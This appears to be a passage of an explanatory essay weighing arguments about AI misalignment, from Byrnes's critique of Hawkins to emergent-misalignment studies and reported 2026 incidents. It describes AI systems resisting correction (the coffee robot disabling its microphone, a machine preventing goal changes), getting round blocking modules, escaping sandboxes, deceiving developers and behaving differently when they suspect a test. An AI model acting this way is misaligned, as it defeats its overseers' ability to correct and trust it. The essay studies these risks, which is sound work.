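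Byrnes turns the conversation into a two-part design. A planner, playing the role of the neocortex, proposes plans. A "judge", playing the role of the old brain, scores them as good or bad, and the robot carries out those that score well. Hawkins's map is the planner, and it may well have no drives of its own. But a robot sent to Mars also needs a judge, so Byrnes asks what code the judge should contain.

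Byrnes thinks the judge has to be fairly simple. If it were an intelligent machine that understood the world, it would need a motivation of its own, and the designers would face the original problem again. But it has to score very complicated plans. For example, the robot may need a machine that makes oxygen, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant, and the judge has no concept of a lubricant. He proposes that the judge memorise values, working backwards from the goal. It starts by rating the finished colony as good. When the planner shows that an oxygen machine leads to a colony, the judge marks that pattern in the planner's activity as good too, and so on down to the lubricant. He thinks the human brain works in much the same way.

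Both kinds of misalignment can arise in this design. The outer kind comes from the rule that people write into the judge. Byrnes imagines a machine running a company whose lawyers insist on a single rule, that a higher share price is good. It makes sensible business decisions for a year or two while it learns. Then it works out that it could hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity, as long as nobody can restore the computers afterwards. Share price is an obviously bad goal, but Byrnes points out that any replacement must also fit into a simple judge, so it will only roughly approximate what people want. Pursuing a rough approximation very hard can lead far away from what people want.

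Inner misalignment comes from the memorised values. The judge may have marked a pattern as good because it once led towards the colony, and the mark may remain after the pattern stops doing so. The planner then pursues something that the judge's rule would reject if applied to the result.

Byrnes's example of this is Hawkins himself. Hawkins has an old brain that supplies him with drives, and in *A Thousand Brains* he explains how the neocortex can thwart them and recommends doing so. Dawkins's foreword gives everyday cases, such as refusing cake or having sex without wanting children. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan to defeat his own motivation system and still be baffled that a machine might do the same.

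Hawkins could answer that he would never give a machine anything like lust or hunger, so it would have no such drives to thwart. That deals with those particular drives but not with the structure, because the Mars robot still has one part that understands the world and another that is supposed to direct the first. Hawkins also slips in a passage that Dawkins quotes, where he hopes for a future "driven by intelligence and its desire to understand the world". He may mean this figuratively, but it is inconsistent with treating intelligence as a map, which has no desires.

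One reader of Byrnes's review proposed a better judge, a neural network trained only to recognise patterns, which would need no motivations of its own. Byrnes was open to this and said that he had simplified for readers new to the subject. But he asked how anyone would train it, and doubted that 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it would be enough. This objection is weaker than his others because he shows only that nobody knows whether such training would work.

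### How a robot could come to resist a new order

To answer Hawkins's point about ignored requests, Byrnes borrows the example of a coffee-fetching robot from Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*. Suppose the robot's judge gives one point to any plan that ends with the coffee delivered and nothing to any other.

1. The owner asks for coffee, and the robot sets off.
2. The owner decides to have tea instead and walks over to tell the robot.
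3. The planner predicts what will happen. The robot will hear the order, its goal will change, it will bring tea, and the coffee will never arrive.
4. The judge still uses the old rule, because the new order hasn't reached it yet. It gives this future zero points.
5. The planner looks for something better. If the robot switches off its microphone now, it won't hear the order, and the coffee will arrive. The judge gives this plan one point.
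6. The robot switches off its microphone.

Nobody instructed the machine to ignore second requests. This is a small household example of instrumental convergence, and Byrnes says that similar reasoning leads to machines that copy themselves. The example also shows what is wrong with the self-driving car comparison. Today's car can't foresee its passenger's next request, so it doesn't try to block it. A machine that is intelligent by Hawkins's definition could foresee such a request, because its rich model of the world includes its owner.

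Hawkins knew of Russell's argument, but said at a Numenta meeting that he found it hard to believe, because a person who is pursuing something aggressively can still agree to stop when asked. Byrnes replied that the robot will follow a new goal once the programmers have changed it, but might first stop them from making the change. He compared the robot to a novelist in the middle of a masterpiece, who would refuse brain surgery that removed the wish to write.

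Byrnes also conceded that it is too strong to say a machine with an objective will *always* find a way to stop people from interrupting it, which is how Hawkins read Russell. A machine without much foresight, or without knowledge of itself, couldn't plan to resist. Some goals also favour cooperation. If the judge gives its point for doing whatever the owner currently wants, the machine scores by listening and bringing tea, not by switching off the microphone.

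The coffee example therefore challenges Hawkins's view that designers would have to make a special effort to build a machine that resists its owners, though it doesn't prove that intelligent machines will resist. Byrnes thinks that for many goals, designers would have to make a special effort to prevent resistance.

### Brakes, buttons and machines that only answer questions

The safeguards from Hawkins's second step might do that. Byrnes favours them, but he thinks automatic braking is a misleading model, because nothing else in a car is trying to defeat the brakes. Suppose engineers add a module that detects and blocks any attempt by a robot to copy its own code. The module is simple, for the same reason that the judge is. If the robot has a reason to copy itself, it will look for ways around the module, and it is much cleverer than the module.

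Such a module would still be useful early on, while the machine is learning and might do harm by accident. To work later, it would need the machine to approve of it and repair it if it broke, which again depends on the judge. The alternative is a barrier that no intelligence could get through. Byrnes likes a proposal by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and colleagues that involves several airtight boxes, Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals) and laser interlocks. This has little in common with the ordinary product safety that Hawkins describes.

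Members of Numenta's forum suggested other ways to avoid the problem in *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. One said the coffee robot wouldn't resist because its reward came from pleasing its owner, and an owner who no longer wants coffee won't be pleased to get it. Another proposed letting the owner reward and punish the robot, so that it would learn from experience that ignoring people has bad consequences.

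Byrnes thought that idea was "not crazy" and imagined a remote control with a "good" button and a "bad" button. The trouble is that the same presses could teach the robot different things:

- It could come to value the owner's approval. This is the least bad result, although the robot might still deceive the owner when it expected to get away with it.
- It could come to value the owner's pressing the button, in which case it might force the owner to press it.
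- It could come to value the button's being pressed, in which case it might kill the owner and press it itself.

All three robots would behave well while they were weak and the owner held the remote control. Byrnes didn't know how to tell in advance which one training would produce. He thought the button was promising only if researchers learned to identify a machine's reasons from its internal workings, so that they could reward it for doing the right thing for the right reason.

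The forum member who preferred a robot that aims to please also argued, much as Kraus later did, that other intelligent machines, including those of the US military and the FBI, would oppose a rogue one. Byrnes asked what code should go into the FBI machine's judge. The member first suggested the number of rogue AIs caught, then admitted that this had the same sort of flaw as the share price. He settled on using many signals at once, as animals do. For example, the machine running the company could gain points for the share price and lose them for lawsuits against the company. This is an improvement because several measures are harder to cheat than one, but a clever enough machine could still look for a plan that satisfies all of them and that nobody would want.

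Neither Byrnes's reply nor his review settles who would win such a contest. He tells a story in which the company machine copies itself around the internet and hires freelancers who unknowingly help it make a virus, but he never argues in detail that it would succeed. He makes the first of Hawkins's two improbabilities look much less improbable and mostly doesn't address the second. Hawkins himself weakens the case for the second when he writes that no machine can take over the world's resources "unless we let it", since people might let it a little at a time because each step was convenient.

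The remaining option is to build only the map. A machine that only answered questions about the weather would have no orders to resist. Byrnes says he was enamoured of this idea for a month or two but grew less enthusiastic, partly because he came to doubt that it was as safe as he had thought. He also thinks people will want robots that do things, and that a machine without rewards wouldn't be very good at hard problems, because it needs some way to learn which lines of thought are worth pursuing. He wasn't certain and didn't want to discourage others from trying.

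In the August 2021 *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins said that a map on its own is inert, and that an intelligent system also needs some kind of body, some goals and some idea of dangers to avoid. He said that how to build those in is "a very interesting problem". Byrnes would agree, but he thinks the problem is unsolved and wants researchers to make progress on it before anyone finishes the artificial neocortex, just as Enrico Fermi worked out control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor.

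### Where Harris and Hawkins part

Sam Harris, a writer who takes the danger of advanced AI seriously, put the case for worry to Hawkins in person in *The Future of Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), an episode of his podcast Making Sense. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account, Harris argued that people will build machines that think many times faster than they do, so fast that the makers can't follow what is going on inside. With so much complexity, he argued, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger despite everyone's best efforts.

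Hawkins agreed that there was a risk but denied that it was existential. He said the machines would get only the neocortex. In his view, people who fear them confuse intelligence with the way humans have treated animals and one another, and an intelligent machine would be much more like a smart computer. Engineers could put bad things into it, he said, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that." The listener wasn't reassured, because this depends on engineers' good habits, which can change.

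Hawkins and Harris agree that machines can be faster and smarter than people, and Hawkins's book allows for machines that run a million times faster than a brain. Harris treats uncertainty about how such a mind would behave as a reason for fear, but Hawkins denies that he is uncertain about the part that matters. Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had stopped Harris at the word "intuition" because he thought it was the central problem. In his view, Harris was relying on intuition, while Hawkins himself was describing a mechanism that he understood and was building.

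Fridman also disagreed with some of Harris's intuitions, but he objected to Hawkins's argument. The engineers who built Twitter's recommendation system understood how it worked, he said, but couldn't have known what it would do to society once millions of people used it. Hawkins replied that some things about a technology are unpredictable and others are impossible. Nobody who builds a computer can predict what people will use it for, he said, but the computer will never add a register (a small store for numbers inside the processor) to itself, whatever software it runs.

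The argument depends on which side of this distinction resistance to correction falls. If resisting correction is like growing a new register, then Hawkins is right and Harris has nothing to fear from a machine that nobody designed to resist. If it is more like software, which a machine can acquire while it runs, then understanding the learning mechanism isn't enough to rule it out. Hawkins's theory supports the second view more than he admits, because he insists that designers can't program intelligence into a machine as a list of rules and that the machine has to learn nearly everything it knows. In Byrnes's design, what the machine learns includes which plans count as good.

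Hawkins and Fridman also differed about self-replication. Fridman thought that companies would have a strong commercial reason to automate the building of robots. Hawkins said that society would have to regulate it, as it does other profitable and harmful things, and told people, "don't ever, ever create a self replicating system". He also thought it would be too difficult for anyone in the next hundred years to build a factory that could build more factories without human involvement. He may be right about factories, but this is less reassuring about software, which he says engineers will be able to clone.

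### Dispositions that nobody designed

In 2021 this was mostly an argument about machines that didn't exist. Researchers have since used language models to test the related question of whether training can produce a harmful disposition that nobody asked for.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe experiments they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model additional training on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

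The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second AI model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion of a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models rarely did. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

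The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. When the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a security class, the effect seemed to disappear. They concluded that the effect depended on the intent implied by the training examples. Secretly sabotaging someone's work suggests a different character from showing students what sabotage looks like.

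Other teams got similar results, with rates of up to 40%, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports. One team looked inside a model and found that the training had strengthened a feature it called a "toxic persona". Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had received no safety training, so safety training can't be the only cause.

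In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three of the usual fixes for such a fault: mixing the bad examples with good ones, adding good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable in that setting. All three can remove the problem on ordinary questions, but it came back when the questions resembled the bad training data.

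In one test, the bad examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and all the other recipes were harmless. In another, the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation, and the reminder was a request to answer as Python code.

| Share of bad examples in training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the bad data |
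|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even training on 10,000 well-behaved examples after the insecure code did not remove the hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues also revised one of the original comparisons. Models that had learned insecure code in an educational setting had seemed fine, but GPT-4.1 gave a significant number of misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from that setting. The fixes are still worth using because they reduced the problem even when the cues were present, but a developer who tests only ordinary questions may wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

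Later work suggests treating the headline rates with some caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it much more brittle than earlier papers imply. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a finding that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also notes that the cause is still in dispute.

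On the other side, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly, which suggests that the fine-tuning drew on something already there. The exact percentages are unreliable, but several groups have now produced the effect.

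This result counts against Hawkins's claim that machines will have no drives like ours "unless we purposely put them there". The researchers deliberately trained the model on faulty code, but they didn't intend it to praise Nazis or express a wish to see humans enslaved, and they were surprised when it did. If training on something else can produce a harmful disposition as a side effect, designers' good intentions don't guarantee its absence.

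Hawkins could reasonably reply that the greed and aggression in language models' answers may be copied from the text they learn from, which was written by people with old brains. That would fit his view that such motives come from evolution and not from intelligence. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a machine can understand humans without becoming like them, just as he could study apes without having to be one. That is plausible for a machine that keeps its model of people separate from whatever decides its actions. A language model doesn't obviously keep them separate, because it answers by drawing on what it has learned about how people write. One of the machines Hawkins imagines in his book also learns by crawling around the internet, where it would read much the same text.

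The experiments leave much of Hawkins's case intact. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". The models gave vicious answers to some questions and ordinary answers to others, but they weren't pursuing a plan. The main tests didn't examine whether a model would resist a new order, as the coffee robot does. The results also have no bearing on his second improbability, that a machine could gather enough power to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

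Hawkins would also say that these are the wrong machines to judge by. His chapter on present-day AI is titled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", and he thinks that no system is truly intelligent unless it models the world as a brain does. If so, a fault in GPT-4o is weak evidence about an artificial neocortex that learns by moving around and handling things. But then his reassurance doesn't cover GPT-4o, because he argued that machines built on his plan would be harmless by themselves, and companies are building and selling machines on a different plan.

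## Can misalignment be fixed by releasing AI and correcting it?

Hoffman expects AI to have faults, some of them serious. He wants companies to release it in steps, so that many people use it, the faults are found and the next version corrects them. In *Superagency*, he and Beato present this as a more reliable way to make AI safe than bans, pauses or a demand for proof in advance. The approach doesn't depend on how a machine works inside, so it covers the language models that Hawkins's theory leaves out.

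### Doomers, Gloomers, Zoomers and Bloomers

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato sort the people who argue about AI into four camps:

- **Doomers** believe that, in the worst case, misaligned superintelligent agents might destroy humanity.
- **Gloomers** believe that Doomers draw attention away from nearer risks, such as job losses, disinformation and bias.
- **Zoomers** believe that the gains from AI will greatly exceed its risks.
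- **Bloomers** believe that AI can speed up human progress, but that people must develop and release it with care.

Hoffman is a Bloomer. A Knowledge at Wharton report on his January 2025 talk describes Bloomers as driving forward while tapping the brakes. He and Beato write that Bloomers can accept some government regulation. But they think the fastest way to make AI safer is to give people with many different values and intentions access to it.

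The camps are defined partly by what people expect and partly by what they want done, so one person can belong to two of them. Altman signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, which makes him a Doomer by this definition, but he also runs OpenAI, the company best known for iterative deployment.

Hoffman and Beato's *Superagency* (2025) seems to give more attention to answering the Gloomers, who favour official oversight, than the Doomers, though it is not established how many of its 259 pages answer each group. None of the eleven chapter titles mentions misalignment, extinction or loss of control, while several concern law, data and testing. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews names the Gloomers as the people Hoffman and Beato take issue with. Urban Lehner, who reviewed the book for Asia Times, complains that Hoffman and Beato never say how serious the risk of a "Terminator scenario" is,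 or how to meet it if it isn't negligible. Lehner liked the book and suspected that Hoffman had a convincing answer, but he did not find one in it.

### Why release might make AI safer

Hoffman sets out the reasoning in his introduction, which the podcast host Rufus Griscom reprinted in *What Could Possibly Go Right?*. He starts by claiming that people will create any technology they can. Because groups compete, he argues, agreeing to hold back is hard within one country and much harder worldwide, which he compares to herding cats that are armed and have different gods. A safety writer can accept much of this, since it supports the premise that someone will build AI that outmatches humans at planning.

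Hoffman adds that nobody can predict what a new technology will do. In 1961, Time magazine reported that labour experts expected automation to keep adding to the "permanently unemployed". When Hoffman wrote, US unemployment was lower than in 1961. He concludes that if nobody can stop AI or plan its future in detail, people should release it, watch what happens and change course when the evidence calls for it.

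Releasing AI and correcting it could work better than testing alone, because millions of users ask for things that the company's testers never thought of. Small steps also help. If each version is only slightly more capable than the last, its faults should be only slightly worse than those engineers have already handled.

Hoffman and Beato also argue that innovation makes products safer. Lehner repeats one of their examples from the early, unregulated days of the car. Drivers had to start the engine with a hand crank, which could kick back and break a wrist, an arm or a jaw. In 1911 Charles Kettering invented the electric starter. Cadillac offered it the next year, which helped the brand's reputation for luxury, and other makers eventually fitted it as standard without being ordered to. A precautionary rule that froze car design in 1910 would have kept the hand crank in use.

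That is a good argument against freezing a technology early. But the electric starter was an easy case for the market. A driver who broke a wrist cranking an engine knew the cause at once, and would pay more for a car that didn't need a crank. Leaded petrol was a harder case. In 1921 a researcher at Kettering's laboratory at General Motors found that lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking. The lead poisoned people slowly, most of them weren't the ones choosing the fuel, and it took government rules to remove it from American cars decades later. When the United States began to regulate car safety nationally in 1966, a common view was that safety didn't sell. It does now, at least in some forms, so the history of the car partly supports both sides.

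Misalignment looks more like the lead than the crank. A system that hides its aims doesn't cause its user an obvious injury, as the crank did when it broke a wrist, and an extinction risk falls on everyone, including people who never bought the product. Customers will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but it is less clear that they would pay for one whose distant successors are less likely to seize power.

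Hoffman accepts some rules. He and Beato suggest that standard tests, or benchmarks, should come before new laws. In McCarty Carino's Marketplace interview, *"Superagency" explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), Hoffman says that governments should act now against the most catastrophic outcomes, such as AI in the hands of terrorists or rogue states. He also hoped to preserve a part of President Biden's executive order that asked large developers to run safety teams and "red teams", which attack a model to find its weaknesses. President Trump repealed the order on his first day in office, about a week before the book came out. Hoffman responded that private industry now had even more responsibility.

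### Driving to the airport

Hoffman thinks much of the case for caution relies on too high a standard of safety. He told McCarty Carino that if you refuse to drive to the supermarket until someone proves nothing can go wrong, you will never get there. If governments had held back the car until it caused no deaths, nobody would have one. He and Beato similarly write that a ban on robbery can't guarantee that nobody will rob you, but it makes robbery less likely.

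Hoffman is right that zero risk is an impossible standard, but a safety writer who puts the chance of extinction at 10% isn't asking for zero. The question is how large the risk is. Asked about Hinton's fears in Liedtke's *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (2025), Hoffman said he compares risks with the drive to the airport, which is more dangerous than the flight. He doesn't worry much about a risk at that level. If someone tells him the risk is much bigger and could be existential, he replies that this is a reason to "put more energy into being protective in navigating and steering it".

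American roads have a little over one death for every hundred million miles driven, so a twenty-mile trip to the airport carries a roughly one in four million risk of death. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. By Hoffman's rule, anyone who takes Hinton at all seriously should be in the second category. Hoffman evidently doesn't believe Hinton's estimate. He told McCarty Carino that an accidental takeover by machines was a "very remote possibility", but he gave no reason.

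His more original argument is that AI may lower the *total* risk to humanity. He believes that only AI can work fast enough to detect a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, analyse it and produce vaccines in time. In his introduction, he adds nuclear war, climate change and resource depletion to the threats that AI could reduce. On this view, holding AI back to avoid one catastrophe makes another more likely, so a careful person must also count the deaths that caution causes.

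A little arithmetic makes the argument exact. Let *N* be the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation during some period, *r* the fraction of that danger which AI would remove, and *A* the danger that AI adds. For small risks, AI makes people safer overall if

*A* < *r* × *N*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the other dangers add up to a 6% risk over a century and that AI would halve it. AI would then be worth having for safety alone if its own risk were below 3%. The bottom of Hinton's range for AI's own risk is 10% over thirty years. At that level, even if AI removed every other danger, the argument would fail unless those dangers added up to more than 10% over the same period, which would be a very pessimistic estimate.

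The inequality also compares AI with no AI at all, but few people propose having no AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the attempt to build superintelligence. A system that designs vaccines may not need to plan better than humans do, so people could perhaps have much of the benefit without the most dangerous part. A delay also gives up the benefit only while it lasts. If the 6% is spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay gives up a tenth of AI's three-point benefit, or 0.3 percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile if researchers used the time to lower the risk from AI by more than that.

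Hoffman's reply is that the delay may not happen. If one country stops and another carries on, the first gives up its vaccines and the danger from AI stays the same. So his argument about total risk depends on his earlier claim that countries can't coordinate.

AI could also raise *N*. Hoffman acknowledges in the introduction that some people expect malicious humans to cause catastrophes with AI well before machines act alone. By July 2026 he was making a similar point about cyberattacks, writing in the newsletter essay "Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here" that AI helps attackers first and defenders second, and that the dangerous years in between have already begun. He can still hold that defenders win in the end, but at least in this field, the protection he promises comes after the danger.

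### Which failures can people undo?

Safety writers seem to have published few direct replies to *Superagency*, if any. They generally answer the case for iterative deployment as Yudkowsky and Soares do, by arguing that correction works only while people survive the failure and can still change the AI. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car because the car doesn't resist or evade repair, but a misaligned AI might.

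Releasing AI in small steps doesn't remove this difficulty. Even if each version is only slightly more capable than the last, one of them will still be the first that could win, and its makers may not know which one it is.

Publishing a model's weights is already a mild example of a release that nobody can reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. In Goldman's *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (2025), Hoffman said his main concern about open models was whether terrorists, criminals or rogue states could easily retrain them. He added that there was as yet "an absence of testing data". Hoffman's approach, which he calls a compass, lets people correct their course along the way, but it can't recall weights that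 others have copied.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies make 50 major releases and each has a 10% chance of a serious failure, for an average of five serious failures. Let *s* be the share of serious failures that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one irreversible failure is then 1 − (1 − 0.1*s*)⁵⁰.

| Share of serious failures that nobody can undo | Chance of at least one in 50 releases |
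|---|---|
| 1% | about 5% |
| 5% | about 22% |
| 20% | about 64% |

Two people could agree on how often AI fails and still disagree about whether to continue, because one believes the first row of this table and the other believes the last.

Hoffman would object that the failure rate shouldn't stay at 10%. The purpose of iterative deployment is to learn, so the fiftieth release should be much safer than the first. If each release is a tenth less likely to fail than the one before it, the 64% in the last row drops to about 18%, and the 5% in the first row to about 1%.

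But the share may not stay constant either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an AI agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to the paper, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage "only grows" as models become more capable and get more access. A year earlier, the company's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 such access was routine.

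If failures fell from 10% of releases to 1%, but the share of failures that nobody can undo rose from 1% to 20%, the chance of at least one irreversible failure over 50 releases would roughly double, from about 5% to almost 10%. Someone who counted only failures would see a tenfold improvement and miss this increase.

A good record is also weak evidence about what share of failures are irreversible. Suppose people have recovered from all five serious failures so far. The chance of that is 95% if 1% of failures are irreversible, and 33% if 20% are. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by about three to one, which is some evidence but far from conclusive. It also counts only if future failures are like past ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the share is close to zero while AI is weak and close to 100% once it can defeat humanity. If so, everyone should expect a long run of recoveries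 before that point.

People can also try to lower the share directly. Anthropic's engineers do this by restricting what an agent can reach, so that even a bad failure does limited damage. They had relied on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to ask users for permission at each turn, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more they saw. This is a problem for any plan that counts on users to notice faults. In April 2026 the company decided that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do too much damage for a broad release, and it restricted who could use it.

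*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, whose view lies between Hoffman's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He favours a "kitchen sink" approach of pursuing most of the available ways to reduce takeover risk at once, including mechanisms to slow an intelligence explosion, and thinks many of the measures are easy wins. Slowing the explosion would give people longer to notice a failure and respond, so it helps iterative deployment even if no single measure is enough.

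### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious failures in 2026, and people recovered from them. On 1 September, the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI agents had broken out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)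 attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had changed its containment and monitoring within a month, and planned an independent review with METR.

An optimist can fairly claim these as examples of correction at work. Systems failed, nobody lost control permanently, and the companies changed what they did. But ordinary users didn't discover the faults, and the harm came before release. Hoffman's method assumes that a system first affects the outside world when it is released. A capable agent can do so while its makers are still testing it, so companies have to take small steps internally as well as in releasing AI.

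OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-6 Astra is a strong example of tapping the brakes, as Hoffman recommends. In August, the company told Axios that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company began a phased release on 3 September. It first limited the model to businesses so that they could fix their own weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

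On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

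OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the best evidence for the engineering answer. Tests caught a misaligned model, and the company gave up a product that it wanted to sell. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The case also counts against a strong reading of the premise about testing, because it shows that tests can catch some deceptive models.

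This case is weaker evidence for releasing AI and then correcting it, because OpenAI corrected the model by not releasing it. Checking a model and holding it back if it fails is closer to the precaution that Hoffman distrusts, although here the company imposed it on itself. Jackson credits OpenAI but thinks relying on any company for such decisions is reckless. A rival might use the delay to get ahead, and OpenAI intends to build future versions on the same base model. Hoffman gives a reason to share this worry when he writes in his introduction that competing groups are "generally adept at rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good".

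On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version that OpenAI *had* released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into shared software projects. The model was released in careful steps and was still worse than its predecessors in this respect. Safety therefore doesn't automatically improve with each version, contrary to the assumption behind the learning curve in the illustration.

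### Better scores from more suspicious models

Anthropic's results were more encouraging. One of its tests uses a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a model away from everything else. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, an intermediate model, did so in 3.3%. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that the new model was less inclined to escape in controlled tests.

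A fall of more than 90% within months is what we should expect if Hoffman is right. Mythos 5 had misbehaved conspicuously, the company worked on the problem, and its next models misbehaved that way far less often. The measure covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and 3.1% is still a high rate for a system that people will run millions of times. But the drop is a large improvement if it carries over to ordinary use.

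Whether it does carry over is uncertain because models may suspect that they are being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

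In an extreme case, the model would have been equally suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox and misbehaved only when it suspected nothing. The overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it misbehaved in about three-quarters of the scenarios it took to be real. Nothing suggests that the truth is anywhere near this bad. The two figures come from different tests, and considering that something might be a test isn't the same as believing it or behaving better because of it.

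GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample. In the institute's simulations, it often appeared to recognise that it was in one and attacked anyway. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, said the behaviour was still concerning because the model was unsure, and some of its targets were ones it had stated were real. A model that recognises a test can therefore behave worse in it than it would outside, as well as better. Either way, engineers have less reliable evidence for deciding what to correct. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

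### The time left for corrections

Correction also takes time, and there is less of it now than when *Superagency* came out. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, up from the fourfold increase mentioned earlier. If engineers needed six months to understand a fault and fix it properly, models would by then handle tasks more than three times as long, compared with twice as long at the older pace. The fix might be for a kind of model that nobody uses any more.

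METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the company's recent speed-up. The same help could speed up alignment research, as Kraus hopes. If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, the engineers are no worse off. They fall behind if AI is better at making systems capable than at finding out what those systems will do, and capability is generally easier to measure.

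Hoffman partly anticipated this, saying in his Wharton talk that the transformation would happen "at a faster speed than anything else in history". He was partly explaining why people are afraid, but the speed also weakens his comparison with the car. Drivers, manufacturers and lawmakers had most of a century to learn from crashes, and cars didn't become ten times more powerful every year during that time.

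One remedy is to slow down, which Hoffman resists. In the introduction he lists pauses among the efforts to "stop history" that he says won't help people meet the challenge of AI. Yet by September 2026 OpenAI, whose method he recommends, had paused much of its development and some internal work on Astra, and had shelved a finished model. That month Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

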